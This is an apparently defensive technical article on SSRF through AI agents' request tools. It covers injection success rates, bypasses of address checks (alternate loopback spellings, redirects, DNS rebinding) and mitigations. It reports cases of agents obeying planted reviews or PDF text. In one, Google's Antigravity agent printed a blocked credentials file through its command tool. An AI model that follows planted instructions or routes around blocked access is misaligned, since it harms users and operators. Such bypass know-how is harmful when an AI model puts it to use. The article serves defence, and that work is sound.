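| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% | Gray Swan with OpenAI | OpenAI |
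| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker, indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 1 | 0.2% | Gray Swan's benchmark | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 2.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | 20.0% | Gray Swan's benchmark | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All injection tests in its system card | Varies | Similar to Opus 5 or better | Anthropic's report | Anthropic |

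These figures show how readily models follow planted text in general. None of them is for requests to internal addresses, so an operator has to guess how well they apply to SSRF.

It may carry over imperfectly, because deleting files or paying a stranger is suspicious in almost any task, but opening a web address is what a request tool is for. The form of the address is not a reliable warning either. TicketOracle's public concert data sits at a private address, so its assistant has to open some internal addresses and refuse others. A programmer's agent opens pages on the loopback address all day to check the site it is building, and a model trained to refuse every such address would be useless for that work.

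Models may also be more likely to follow an instruction that fits the user's task than an obviously hostile one. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a personal assistant running on GPT-5, an older model. The attacker provided one of three products or services being compared and could write only the text about its own offer. In that text, it planted instructions for the assistant to favour the offer, connect it with what the assistant knew about the user and propose further help with it. The attacker wrote the text in advance, knowing nothing about the user.

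Wang and colleagues ran 144 cases with neutral text and the same 144 with the planted text, in three software environments. With the planted text, simulated users chose the attacker's offer more often in every combination of environment and user model. The average increase ranged from 33.7 percentage points in one environment to 77.4 in another. The offer always met the user's basic requirements, so it was always a plausible recommendation. The study involved no internal addresses or forbidden tool calls, so it provides no direct evidence about SSRF. It does suggest that an agent could be more likely to carry out an instruction presented as part of looking up a kettle than the same instruction presented as an order to take data from the staff directory.

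### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack is text written before the test and sent unchanged, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the model responds. TicketOracle and Gray Swan's benchmark both used fixed attacks, though people first wrote Gray Swan's to defeat other models. A model can do well on a fixed collection because its developers trained it on similar attacks, and still fail against a new kind of attack.

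OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to evaluate them. In the evaluation, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent. Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker. On Gray Swan's attacks, the reduction in the failure rate within 15 attempts was smaller, to about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

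The two measures also differ because one is an average per query and the other allows 15 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.21 per cent, 15 attempts would succeed at most about 3 per cent of the time if each were no more likely to succeed than the average query. Astra's rate on Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5 per cent, so those attacks were evidently harder for it to resist than OpenAI's own.

More attempts always help an attacker, but usually by less than the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts, where p is the success rate of a single attempt and n is the number of attempts. The table applies the formula to three models that have published results for both single and repeated attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

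| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower because the single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If a model resists every attempt in a third of the scenarios, the overall success rate can't exceed two thirds, however many attempts the attacker makes. In the other scenarios, the attacker may succeed within a few attempts. An operator can't tell from the average which kind of scenario their agent resembles.

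For Claude Opus 4.6, turning on the extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. VentureBeat also reported that attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 about 31 per cent of the time before safeguards were applied. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Because such safeguards run alongside the model, comparing these two figures shows progress in the model itself only if both tests left the safeguards off. Even if the 129 scenarios are independent, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

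A kitchen shop is unlikely to pay for the strongest model to answer product questions, so results for cheaper models matter more to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick and repetitive work. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments. It was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical interface. Most of the tests were run without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

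These adaptive results come from a model's developer, while the university experiments (TicketOracle and the study by Wang and colleagues) used fixed text. The obvious missing experiment would have independent researchers repeatedly revise a planted review until a current model opens an internal address or the researchers give up.

### Relying on the model's training

The best argument for relying on training is that a model that ignores planted instructions protects every tool the agent has. That includes tools whose developers forgot to write an address check and tools that such a check does not cover, such as those the agent used in the Azure DevOps attack. Operators don't have to configure anything, and the protection has improved quickly. In the July benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5.

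Even a small rate adds up, because a planted review gets a new attempt whenever a customer asks about the product. If 1,000 customers ask about the kettle and the model obeys the review 0.2 per cent of the time, the expected number of forged requests is two, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the forged request deletes the staff directory, a single one is enough to do the damage.

A model that resists planted text may still obey a malicious user, and in a public chat the user may be the attacker. OpenAI tests this separately and reports that Astra withstood 99.99 per cent of attempts to override the developer's instructions. That result is relevant only if the operator has written an instruction that the attack would have to override, and the direct attacks on TicketOracle succeeded when there was none. In Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious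 requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated, even though it is among the most resistant to injection. Those requests have little in common with a question about a kettle, but they show that a model can get better at resisting injection without getting better at refusing malicious users.

The operator also has limited control over the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that their results apply to the versions OpenRouter served in April 2026. If the operator switches to a cheaper model, or the provider replaces the old one, the rate may change greatly even though the operator's own code stays the same. In TicketOracle, the same application with the same unprotected tool carried out the request between 0 and 10 times out of 10, depending on the model.

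OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In the meantime, an address check can protect the staff directory, because the support agent has no reason to contact it. Internal services that the agent does need, such as one that looks up customers' orders, are harder to protect because the check has to allow those requests. Whether an attacker can misuse such a service through a planted review depends on how well the model resists the planted instructions and on what data the service will return.

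## Checking the address before the request is sent

An address check has to establish where a request will go, which the text of a web address often doesn't show. An ordinary-looking name can lead to the shop's own server, and a public page can redirect the request tool to a different address after the check has finished. Most of the published failures come from checks that examined only the text, or looked up the destination once and then left other code to determine where to connect.

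### The steps of a sound check

The domain name system (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses. A domain's owner decides which addresses its names lead to and can choose private ones. An address is either IPv4, written as four numbers separated by dots, or the longer IPv6, and one name can have several of each.

A sound check is ordinary code in the request tool. For every web address the tool receives, it does the following:

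1. Parse the address once into protocol, host, port and path, and use the same parts for the check and the request.
2. Refuse any protocol except http and https.
3. Look up the host and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address it resolves to. Refuse if the lookup fails.
4. Refuse if any of those addresses is in a forbidden range.
5. Connect to one of the addresses just tested, without looking up the name again.
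6. If the response is a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new address, up to a fixed number of redirects.

Parsing the address only once matters because two parsers can read it differently. A web address may contain a user name and password before the host, and parsers don't always agree on where the password ends and the host begins. A check with its own parser could approve one host while the request library contacts another. The redirect check in Docs.rs' *rmcp-server-kit 1.3.2*, the source code of a toolkit for MCP servers, avoids the problem by refusing any address that contains a user name or password.

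Limiting which protocols the tool can use keeps it from reading files on the local disk. PraisonAI's crawl tool could read such files when it fell back on Python's built-in web library.

Looking up the host also deals with alternative spellings. An IPv4 address is really one large number, and the dotted form is a convenience for people. For 127.0.0.1 the number is

127 × 256³ + 0 × 256² + 0 × 256 + 1 = 2,130,706,433

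and many programs accept it in place of the dotted form. A check that compares text finds no match with "127.0.0.1", but the system's lookup function usually turns both spellings into the same address. The toolkit for MCP servers has a blunter rule for the addresses it uses in sign-in: it refuses every numeric host, public or private, and leaves names to a later check.

The check has to reject an address if the lookup fails. *CVE-2026-55537*, by the security-testing company SecureLayer7, describes a flaw in PraisonAI's code for webhooks, which are addresses that a program notifies when a job finishes. If the lookup failed, the code ignored the error and accepted the address. An attacker could submit a name that did not exist yet, then create it with an internal address before the notification went out.

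The forbidden ranges include loopback and private addresses, and the link-local range that contains the cloud metadata service's address. The sample fix in OSV's April advisory on the crawl tool lists five ranges for IPv4 and three for IPv6. These cover the common cases but none of the IPv6 ranges whose addresses contain an IPv4 address. IPv6-only networks use one such form, NAT64, to reach IPv4-only machines. According to a July 2026 advisory from GitLab, the handwritten check in ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, did not recognise the NAT64 ranges, so it treated the metadata service's address, written in this form, as public. The flaw matters only on networks with a NAT64 gateway, and according to the advisory, an attacker could in practice mostly only learn which internal addresses respond.

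Developers can avoid most of this by using a maintained library to classify addresses and by testing any embedded IPv4 address separately. However, some companies give an internal service a public address and use a firewall to admit only their own servers. A library will classify that address as public, but the request tool runs on one of the admitted servers and can reach the service, so the operator has to add the address to the forbidden list by hand.

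### DNS rebinding

In DNS rebinding, the owner of a domain name makes it resolve to a public address when the check looks it up and to an internal address when the tool connects. The owner can give the first DNS answer a very short expiry time so that the second lookup has to fetch a new one.

Write A(h, t) for the set of addresses that host name h resolves to at time t, and F for the set of forbidden addresses. A check at time t₁ establishes that

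A(h, t₁) ∩ F = ∅

which means that none of the addresses was forbidden at that moment. If the request library looks up the name again at a later time t₂, it connects to a member of A(h, t₂), about which the check has established nothing. The remedy is to connect to a member of A(h, t₁), which developers call pinning the connection.

Repeated checks don't help if the program looks up the hostname again after the last one. GitLab's *GHSA-rjvw-7vvw-549v* (2026) describes how PraisonAI validated a webhook address twice, once when the request for a job arrived and again when the program created the job. After the job finished, the program passed the original hostname to the request library, which looked it up again. According to SecureLayer7, this lookup could happen minutes or hours later, so an attacker could edit the DNS record in the meantime without needing precise timing.

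With pinning, only the address the tool connects to has to pass the test. Testing every address the host name resolves to is still sensible, because many libraries try the next address when one doesn't respond. The tool also has to give the server the original host name, since one machine often hosts many sites, and verify the site's certificate against that name. Request libraries don't always make this easy, which may be why so many checks omit it.

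### Three destinations

Suppose a customer asks the kitchen shop's agent for the kettle's manual, and the model requests the manufacturer's page. The protocol is https, the name resolves to two public addresses, and neither is forbidden. The tool connects to one of them and returns the page. The check adds almost no work, because the tool needed the lookup anyway.

Now suppose a planted review leads the model to request a page on a domain the attacker owns, whose DNS record contains the private IP address of the shop's stock server. The URL looks as ordinary as the manufacturer's. The lookup returns an IP address beginning with 192.168, so the tool refuses the request and never contacts the stock server. However, the lookup has already reached the attacker's DNS server, so the attacker learns that the model followed the instruction. The model could even include a few characters of data in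 the host name. Only a rule that checks the host name before any lookup, such as an allowlist, prevents these leaks.

In the last case, the review points to a public page whose server redirects requests to the staff directory's loopback address. The page's address passes every test, so the tool connects to it. The tool then treats the redirect as a new request, finds a loopback address and stops. The attacker's server records one visit but receives nothing from the directory.

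Switching off redirects would also stop this attack, but ordinary sites often use them, for example to send visitors from http to https or from an old page to its replacement. A research agent that couldn't follow them would fail on many harmless pages.

### PraisonAI's partial fixes

PraisonAI added these steps one at a time, which left gaps described in its 2026 advisories. Besides the crawl tool, the framework has a set of "spider tools" that open pages and extract their text and links. These tools already had an address check, but it only compared the host with a short list of exact strings, such as "localhost" and "127.0.0.1". OSV's *PraisonAI spider_tools SSRF protection bypass via alternate loopback host encodings* (2026, PYSEC-2026-2902) describes a test with a harmless server on the loopback address. The researcher tried five other spellings of that address, and each time the tool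 reached the server and returned its text.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47390* (2026) lists this flaw as fixed in version 1.6.40 of PraisonAI's agent package, which corresponds to 4.6.40 of the main package. OSV's *praisonaiagents* (2026) reproduces the full advisory, GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7, by the security researcher Kai Aizen. The new check recognised numeric addresses written in several formats and tested the address each one represented. But it still didn't look up names, so any name with an internal address in its DNS record passed. An attacker could therefore use a permanent DNS record, without rebinding.

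Aizen proved the omission by replacing Python's lookup function with one that always raised an error. The check approved his test name without an error, so it had not called the function. According to the source code comment, the check covered names that resolve to internal targets. A reviewer who read only the comment would have thought the problem was solved.

The same package already contained a better check, in the file with PraisonAI's download function. It looked up the host and tested every address it got back, and Aizen recommended copying it. This check handled hostnames correctly but was incomplete, since he listed pinning as a further change. The spider tools' check also protected a feature that fetches a page when someone mentions its address in a message, so that feature had the same gap as the spider tools.

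The order of these two flaws is hard to reconstruct from the databases, whose entries date from July to August, well after the original advisories. Vulners' *CVE-2026-47390* dates GitHub's advisory on exact strings to 29 May 2026 and the one on unresolved names to 18 June. Miggo's *praisonaiagents* gives the second flaw the number CVE-2026-57126. OSV's *PraisonAI* (2026) lists what appears to be the same flaw under CVE-2026-55526, with a fix in version 1.6.58, whereas GitLab's *GHSA-vxgj-xg5c-p4h7* (2026) gives the fixed version as 1.6.59. The text of Aizen's advisory lists versions up to 1.6.39 as affected, but that can't be the upper limit because the check he criticises was introduced by the fix in 1.6.40.

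On the same day in June, GitLab's *GHSA-6h9p-93hq-q7h6* (2026) reported that the spider tools checked only the first address. The tools used the Requests library, which follows redirects by default, so a public page could redirect a tool to a loopback address and the tool would return the content from that address.

The crawl tool had no check until April. The check added then looked up the hostname, which put it ahead of the spider tools, but it did so only once. It then passed the original URL to a library that looked up the hostname again and followed redirects. Debian's *CVE-2026-55524* describes this as a gap between validating in one place and fetching in another. The check also used a Python function that returns a single IPv4 address, so it could not have detected a hostname's other IPv4 addresses or any IPv6 addresses.

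OSV's April advisory would not have prevented all of this. Its sample code looks up the host and tests every IP address, and its text warns about redirects. But the code then returns the URL unchanged and the request library looks up the host again, so a developer who followed the advice exactly would have written a check that was open to DNS rebinding.

According to SecureLayer7, the patch in version 1.6.58 turned off automatic redirects and checked each redirect target before following it. Debian's entry implies that the same version also fixed DNS rebinding. That seems wrong, because INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61430*, published on 15 July 2026, reports that until version 1.6.78 the crawl tool looked up hostnames again without pinning the IP address.

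CraftedSignal's *PraisonAI Server-Side Request Forgery via DNS Rebinding and Redirects (CVE-2026-61429)* (2026) describes a related flaw in Crawl4AI, the optional package that opens pages in the Chromium browser. A browser looks up hostnames and follows redirects itself, and scripts on a page can make it send further requests. A Python function that approves the first address can't control any of this. The operator has to put the check where all the browser's connections pass through, such as a proxy, or use egress control.

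| Tool | What the check did | What still got through | Flaw | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider tools | Compared exact strings | Other spellings of loopback | CVE-2026-47390 | 1.6.40 |
| Spider tools | Tested numeric addresses | Names with internal addresses | CVE-2026-57126, also CVE-2026-55526 | 1.6.58 or 1.6.59 |
| Spider tools | Tested only the first address | Redirects | GHSA-6h9p-93hq-q7h6 | 1.6.59 |
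| Crawl tool | Looked up the first name once | Redirects and rebinding | CVE-2026-55523, CVE-2026-55524 | 1.6.58, apparently for redirects only |
| Crawl tool | Looked up each name, without pinning | Rebinding | CVE-2026-61430 | 1.6.78 |
| Crawl4AI browser | Checked outside the browser | Redirects and rebinding | CVE-2026-61429 | 1.6.78 |

An operator should therefore treat 1.6.78 as the minimum version, regardless of which version any single advisory gives. Even in that version, the spider tools may still be open to DNS rebinding, because the record of their fix mentions looking up the address and refusing the request on DNS errors, but not pinning the address.

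Each patch mostly fixed the example in the latest report. A developer who reads an advisory that lists spellings of an address is tempted to make the check recognise more spellings, but the general fault was that the check never determined where the address led. The spider tools and webhooks also had their own checks, and the downloader, crawl tool and search tool were fixed separately (CVE-2026-57143). The shared function recommended in an April advisory would have made such piecemeal fixes much less likely, provided that it also opened the connection. PraisonAI's long record doesn't prove that it is worse than other frameworks, since researchers have examined it closely and may have ignored others with the same faults.

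### A redirect in Google's MCP Toolbox

Redirects can defeat a more restrictive design, such as the one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, one of the five projects that made fixes because of Mohiuddin's reports. In its general web tool, the operator configures a service in advance, and the model fills in parameters such as part of the path but doesn't normally choose the host.

NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) explains how an attacker could change the host anyway. Many websites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the request contains. If the operator's service had one, a planted instruction could lead the model to supply that page's path, with an internal address as the target. The service would reply with a redirect to that address, and the Toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led. NVD also mentions a more direct way to change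 the destination but gives no details.

The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. IONIX, which sells security scanning, points out in *CVE-2026-14540* that the malicious value could come from a database record, which is what this product is designed to give agents. IONIX also says it is tracking "ongoing exploitation attempts", but the severity rating on the same page lists exploitation as unreported, so that statement is weak evidence of real attacks.

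According to IONIX, version 1.5.0 added SSRFGuard, which checks numeric addresses and protects against rebinding. The operator can permit private networks, list allowed ranges and add forbidden ones. A product that connects agents to company databases needs these settings because the databases are usually on private networks, and a fixed ban would block access to them. The operator can also use the forbidden ranges to block internal services that have public addresses.

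Google released the fixed version on 18 June 2026, but the CVE entry did not appear until 30 July, so operators who relied on vulnerability databases would not have seen an entry for six weeks after the fix.

### Why the model cannot be the check

TheLibrarian.io sells an assistant that manages e-mail, calendars and documents. In October 2025, the security company Mindgard found that the model was in effect the only check on the addresses requested through the assistant's `web_fetch` tool. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025), published on 17 December, reports that the model refused to open a plain localhost address. When the researchers wrote an internal address in an encoded or less obvious form, the model passed it to the tool, which sent the request.

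In *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists what a logged-in user could reach through the tool. The tool could scan ports inside the company's cloud network, read a page listing the running processes, and open Adminer, a web page for managing databases. According to the notice, an attacker could use Adminer's content to log in to the internal system.

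Like PraisonAI's exact-string check, the model recognised the usual spelling of a local address but missed another. Neither notice reports how many attempts the researchers made or which model the assistant used, so we can't estimate from this case how often models miss such addresses. A newer model would probably recognise more spellings.

Getting better at recognizing internal addresses doesn't help a model catch an ordinary hostname whose DNS record contains a private address. A developer could give the model a DNS lookup tool, but the result might change before the connection opens, and any redirect comes after the model has written its call. Only the code that opens the connection has the information needed for the check.

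TheLibrarian.io responded by having an outside service retrieve web pages, so the requests no longer start in its own network. This fixes the problem for the operator as long as no other tool sends requests from that network. The outside service has to check addresses itself, and it sees every page the assistant opens.

### Blocklists, allowlists and identifiers

The algorithm above uses a blocklist, which forbids listed destinations and permits all others. An allowlist permits only listed destinations. In a third design, the model supplies only an identifier, such as a product number, and the tool builds the address.

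| Design | Requests to internal services | Data sent to an attacker's public server | Cost to a general research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of internal ranges | Blocked if the check includes every step | Not blocked | Small: it loses internal sources unless the operator exempts them |
| Allowlist of hosts | Blocked unless the list includes them | Blocked unless a listed host can store or forward the data | Severe: it can't open most of the pages it finds |
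| Identifiers | Blocked if the tool validates the identifier and checks redirects | Blocked under the same conditions | Severe: it can use only the sources that have a tool |

A blocklist suits a research agent because the agent can't know in advance which sites it will need. If someone asks it to compare kettles, the useful page may be on a forum nobody at the company knows. However, a blocklist also lets the agent contact an attacker's server, and whoever maintains the code has to get every address range and every step of the check right. A range missing from the blocklist lets requests through, and this is harder to notice than a site missing from an allowlist, because somebody will soon report that a legitimate request was blocked.

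An allowlist fits the kitchen shop better. Its support agent needs the websites of perhaps thirty manufacturers, and an employee can add one when the shop takes on a new brand. The list has to be in the tool's code, because Llama ignored one written into its prompt in all ten TicketOracle trials. It also has to cover redirects, because an approved site with an open redirect could otherwise send the tool to any address. It makes sense to keep the tests on addresses too, because a listed name might resolve to a private address through an attack or a mistake.

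LibreChat's documentation describes both designs in its settings for MCP servers. The strict mode works like the allowlist for LibreChat's actions, and the operator can include an internal service by name. The default mode blocks private addresses but allows exemptions, and the documentation's example exempts one private host on one port. For a research agent that also needs the company's wiki, the default mode with a single exemption has the fewest drawbacks. The exemption does make the wiki a possible target, so the operator should weigh that risk before adding it.

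If a tool accepts an identifier instead of a web address, the model can't make most of the dangerous requests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the basic error as letting the model supply a web address where the application expected something like an event number. TicketOracle's tool existed only to look up concerts, so it could have accepted an event number and added it to the end of a fixed address. A planted review could then still make the model look up the wrong concert, but the tool would have no parameter for the admin service's address.

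The tool still has to check the identifier. If it joins the model's text to a fixed address without checking, path elements in the text that mean "go up one level" can take the request outside the intended part of the service. The release notes in *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) list a fix for this in the Toolbox's web tool, dated 21 May. When the identifier is a number, the tool can refuse anything except digits. That rule is far easier to write correctly than a test for internal addresses.

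Another flaw in the Toolbox came from accepting a full address in a design that had mostly avoided them. Services often split long lists into pages and supply a link to the next page. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* describes a tool that accepted such a link as a parameter and sent its access token to whatever host the link named. The token could belong to the user or to the whole service and might expose health records. A blocklist of internal ranges would not have helped, because the attacker's server was on the public internet. The developers could have prevented this by accepting only a page number or marker, or by refusing to send the token to any host other than the service's own.

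Having a record's identifier also doesn't show that the requester is allowed to see the record. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which a shop's chatbot accepted order numbers and returned other customers' e-mail and delivery addresses. The order numbers were predictable, and the service never checked whether the person asking had placed the order.

A research agent can make limited use of identifiers if the search tool numbers its results and the model asks to open result 3 instead of writing an address. A planted sentence can then no longer supply an internal address directly, but an attacker who gets a page into the search results still controls that page's DNS record and redirects, so the tool still needs the full address check. The agent also cannot follow links from one page to the next unless the tool numbers those too. Numbering them would not rule out an attack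 like the one on Claude's memory, which worked by getting the model to choose among links it had permission to open.

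## Limits set by the network, the internal service and the agent's design

An address check protects only the tool that contains it. Willison (2026) describes a test in which PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The agent's file-reading tools blocked access to a credentials file, so the model printed it with a tool that runs commands. An agent with both a request tool and a command tool could get around an address check in the same way, because most machines have a command-line program that sends web requests.

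A network rule applies to traffic from any tool. An internal service can refuse callers who don't log in, and a developer can design the agent so that untrusted text can't influence where requests go. All three controls can still work when the model follows injected instructions and the address check fails.

### Egress control and segmentation

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. The kitchen shop could move its request tool from the application server to a separate machine with no route to the shop's internal services. The agent would send that machine an address and receive the text of the page. A planted review could still make the tool request the stock server's address, but the request would not reach the server.

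Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend egress rules that deny by default, so that the tool can reach an internal service only if there is a clear operational need. Such rules, like an allowlist in the tool's code, don't suit a research agent, which needs to reach most of the public web.

For such an agent, the operator can use a proxy, a program that makes web requests for other programs. A firewall lets the request tool connect only to the proxy. The proxy looks up the host name, refuses internal destinations and opens the connection itself. Redirects and requests from scripts on a page also have to go through it, so it covers the browser traffic that PraisonAI's check missed. The proxy has to connect to the same numeric address it tested, or DNS rebinding works against it too.

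Some programs ignore their proxy settings, so the firewall also has to drop any traffic that bypasses the proxy. For an https request, the tool gives the proxy the host and port but encrypts everything else, so the proxy can allow or block a site but can't distinguish its calendar from its admin page. To do that, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, which would give whoever controls the proxy access to everything the agent reads through it.

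### Why loopback needs separate treatment

The operating system passes a request to the loopback address from one program to another on the same machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network cannot inspect or block it. The shop's staff directory listens on the loopback address. If the request tool stays on the same server, even excellent network rules can still leave the directory exposed.

Moving the tool to another machine solves this, because its loopback address then leads to a machine without the directory. Running the tool in a container, which gives a program an isolated view of the system, usually works too, because a container normally has its own loopback address. But the container shares the host's loopback address if the operator connects it directly to the host's network, which people sometimes do to avoid configuring ports. Kubernetes, a common system for running containers,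 groups them into pods. All the containers in a pod share one loopback address, so a request tool can reach any helper service in its own pod.

If the tool has to stay on a Linux server, the operator can run it under a separate user account and use the server's firewall to refuse loopback connections from that account, except to the ports the tool needs. The directory could also listen on a Unix socket, a connection point that the operating system protects with file permissions. Most request tools accept only ordinary web addresses, which can't refer to such a socket.

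Chromium, the browser that Crawl4AI uses, skips a configured proxy by default for loopback and link-local addresses, including the metadata service's. The operator has to turn off this exception or isolate the browser. A loopback request sent through the proxy reaches the proxy's own machine, which may have an admin page, so the proxy has to refuse these addresses too.

### Permitted services that fetch addresses

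An allowlist can give an agent indirect access to services that aren't on it. Suppose the shop lets its request tool contact an internal converter, which fetches the page at a given address and turns it into a PDF. The converter runs on the same server as the staff directory. A planted review causes the agent to send the directory's address to the converter. The proxy permits the request because the converter is on the allowlist, and the converter fetches the directory's phone list and returns it as a PDF.

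Write N(x) for the destinations that the network rules let x contact, and F for the services that fetch an address supplied by their caller. The effective reach of x is

E(x) = N(x) ∪ ⋃ E(y), taken over every y in N(x) ∩ F

The definition refers to itself because one fetching service may be able to contact another. Suppose an allowlist has 31 entries, made up of thirty manufacturers' sites and the converter. If the converter can contact twelve internal services, the agent can reach 43 destinations. An operator can find the entries that extend the agent's access by checking which permitted services accept an address as a parameter. Each of those services needs its own address check or egress rules.

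Outside services extend an agent's reach on the public internet in the same way. PraisonAI's crawl tool can use Tavily to open pages, so an allowlist that includes Tavily in effect permits the whole public web, including an attacker's server. According to Willison, the default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address that records incoming requests. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can compromise a permitted site or take over one of its subdomains.

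### Internal services that check their callers

A service that requires a login can refuse a forged request even if it comes from the right network. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend authentication on administrative endpoints for this reason. NIST, the United States government's standards institute, gives the general principle in SP 800-207, its 2020 guide to "zero trust" networks. Under that principle, a service should not trust a caller just because of the caller's place on the network, and should grant access for each session separately, with no more rights than the task needs.

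A login protects the directory only if it covers every route. If the kitchen shop protects the directory's main page but leaves the export function open for a nightly backup, an attacker who guesses the export address gets the same phone numbers.

Services should also refuse to change anything in response to a GET request. If TicketOracle's admin service accepted deletions only by POST, the method browsers normally use to submit forms, the assistant could still have read the user list but could not have deleted anyone, because its tool sends only GET requests.

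An internal service can block such reads by requiring a header that an ordinary page fetch doesn't include. Many request tools let the model choose the address but not the headers, so this requirement blocks them even if the header isn't secret.

Amazon's cloud combines these ideas in IMDSv2, the second version of its metadata service, which it introduced in November 2019, a few months after the Capital One breach became public. In the first version, one GET request was enough to read the data. IMDSv2 requires an exchange:

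1. A program on the virtual machine sends a PUT request, a method that ordinary page fetches don't use, with a header stating how long it needs access, up to six hours.
2. The service returns a token that works only on that virtual machine.
3. The program includes the token in a header with each GET request for data.

A tool can't obtain an IMDSv2 token if it sends only GET requests, or use one if it can't set headers. IMDSv2 also refuses token requests that contain a header proxies commonly add to forwarded traffic. By default, it sets the hop limit (the number of network devices that may pass the reply on) to one for the reply with the token, so that reply can't travel beyond the virtual machine. This protects against some machines that forward traffic for outsiders.

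An attacker can bypass IMDSv2 if the operator leaves the first version switched on. LibreChat's actions supported several kinds of request and custom headers, so a user who could create actions might have been able to complete the IMDSv2 exchange. An agent that can run commands on the virtual machine can complete it like any other local program. IMDSv2 also protects only the metadata service, so the shop would have to build a similar protection into its staff directory.

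### When the agent holds valid credentials

A login provides no protection if the forged request carries valid credentials. An automated browser may still have cookies from an earlier login, and some companies run a helper program beside each application that adds a certificate to every outgoing request. The certificate lets the internal service verify that the request came from the support agent, but the service can't tell that a stranger's review prompted it. The company might therefore follow NIST's principle closely and still have a confused deputy.

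McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that an injected instruction runs with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack. The Azure DevOps attack used the user's privileges to get past the wiki's access controls.

The operator can limit the damage by keeping credentials out of the general request tool. A separate order-lookup tool can hold the credentials for the order service and send them only there. A forged request through the general tool then reaches the order service without credentials.

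The order service should also identify the customer the agent is serving. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests, in a case study of a furniture shop's chatbot, that the customer log in when the agent needs to perform an action, or that the application block access to other customers' data for the whole session. A planted instruction can then make the agent misuse only the current customer's account.

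### Rules about where an address came from

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted against data leaks also work against server-side request forgery (SSRF) when the attack starts in fetched text. The application keeps its own record of addresses that the user typed or a trusted search index returned, and it sends requests only to those addresses. If the model copies an internal address from a fetched product review into a tool call, the application doesn't send the request because the address isn't in the record.

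The rule doesn't stop an attacker who types the internal address into the chat, because the record then contains it. A company's search index may list internal pages, so an operator who treats that index as trusted may have approved the addresses the rule was meant to block. The tool still needs the full address check.

Every tool that can send a request needs the rule. Willison describes an attack on Notion's agent in which hidden text in a PDF told the agent to put customer data into a web address and pass the address to the search tool. This tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so a rule that covered only page fetching would not have stopped the leak.

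In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts outbound requests more tightly, to ordinary ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's help page, the mode is meant to prevent the last stage of a data theft, and planted instructions can still affect an answer. Willison approves of the design because ordinary code enforces the limits. He infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security says the mode is for people at elevated risk and that it reduces what ChatGPT can do.

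### Separating reading from choosing

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six agent designs based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The designs apply this principle to different degrees.

The simplest design is the action selector, in which the model translates the user's request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could retrieve a link to the customer's last order, but it couldn't summarise reviews.

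In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the customer asks what people think of the kettle, the plan contains a call to the review tool and no web request, so a planted review can't add one. However, outside text can still change the parameters of a planned call. If the customer asks the agent to open the manual that a reviewer linked to, the plan includes a web request and the reviewer supplies its address, which may be all the control an attacker needs for SSRF.

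In map-reduce, a separate model without tools reads each review and returns only values from a fixed set, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code counts them. A malicious reviewer can still give the kettle false praise, but anybody could do that with an ordinary review. The shop has to choose the categories in advance, and customers don't learn about anything that doesn't fit them, which might include a lid that sticks.

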